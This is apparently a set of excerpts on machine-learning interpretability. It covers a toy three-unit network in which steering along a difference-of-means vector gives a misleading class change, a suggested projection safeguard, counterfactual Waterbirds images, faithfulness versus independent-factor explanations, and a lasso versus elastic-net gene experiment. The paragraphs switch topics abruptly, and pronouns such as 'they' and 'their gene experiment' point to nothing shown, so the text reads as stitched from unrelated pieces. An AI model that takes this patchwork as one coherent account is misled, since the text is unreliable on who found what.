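They also built a small network in which such a change gives a misleading result. It has three hidden units, each active only when its input is positive, and it outputs "class A" when at least one is active. Natural inputs from class A activate the first or second unit, and those from class B activate none. Adding the difference of means to one of the class B representations changes the output to "class A", as it would if the vector captured how the network recognises that class. But the change works by activating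 the third unit, which no natural input activates, so the result doesn't show how the network recognises natural inputs from class A.

As a possible safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the changed representation to the nearest mixture of natural class A representations. In the example, this returns the answer to "class B". However, the nearest mixture is the midpoint between the two natural class A representations, which no input produces either. Staying close to natural representations therefore reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

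A combination missing from the training data may still be possible. No training photograph in Waterbirds shows a waterbird on land, but such photographs are easy to make, and Fel and colleagues tested their classifiers on them. Researchers can also change the input by covering the saw or the wood in a photograph, although the covered patch can look unnatural. Researchers who can change the input can check the prediction from w·c without assuming that moving h along c is realistic.

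Chen and colleagues note that the two approaches agree when features are independent, and they suggest looking for ways to rewrite a model in terms of independent factors. Until such ways are found, they think being faithful to the model is the better choice for most explanations of AI systems.

They also found that how a model is trained can change which features it relies on. The original linear model in their gene experiment used the lasso, a penalty that tends to choose a few features from each correlated group and give the others zero weight. When they switched to the elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated features, the ranking that breaks correlations recovered more of the 40 genes behind the simulated drug response.
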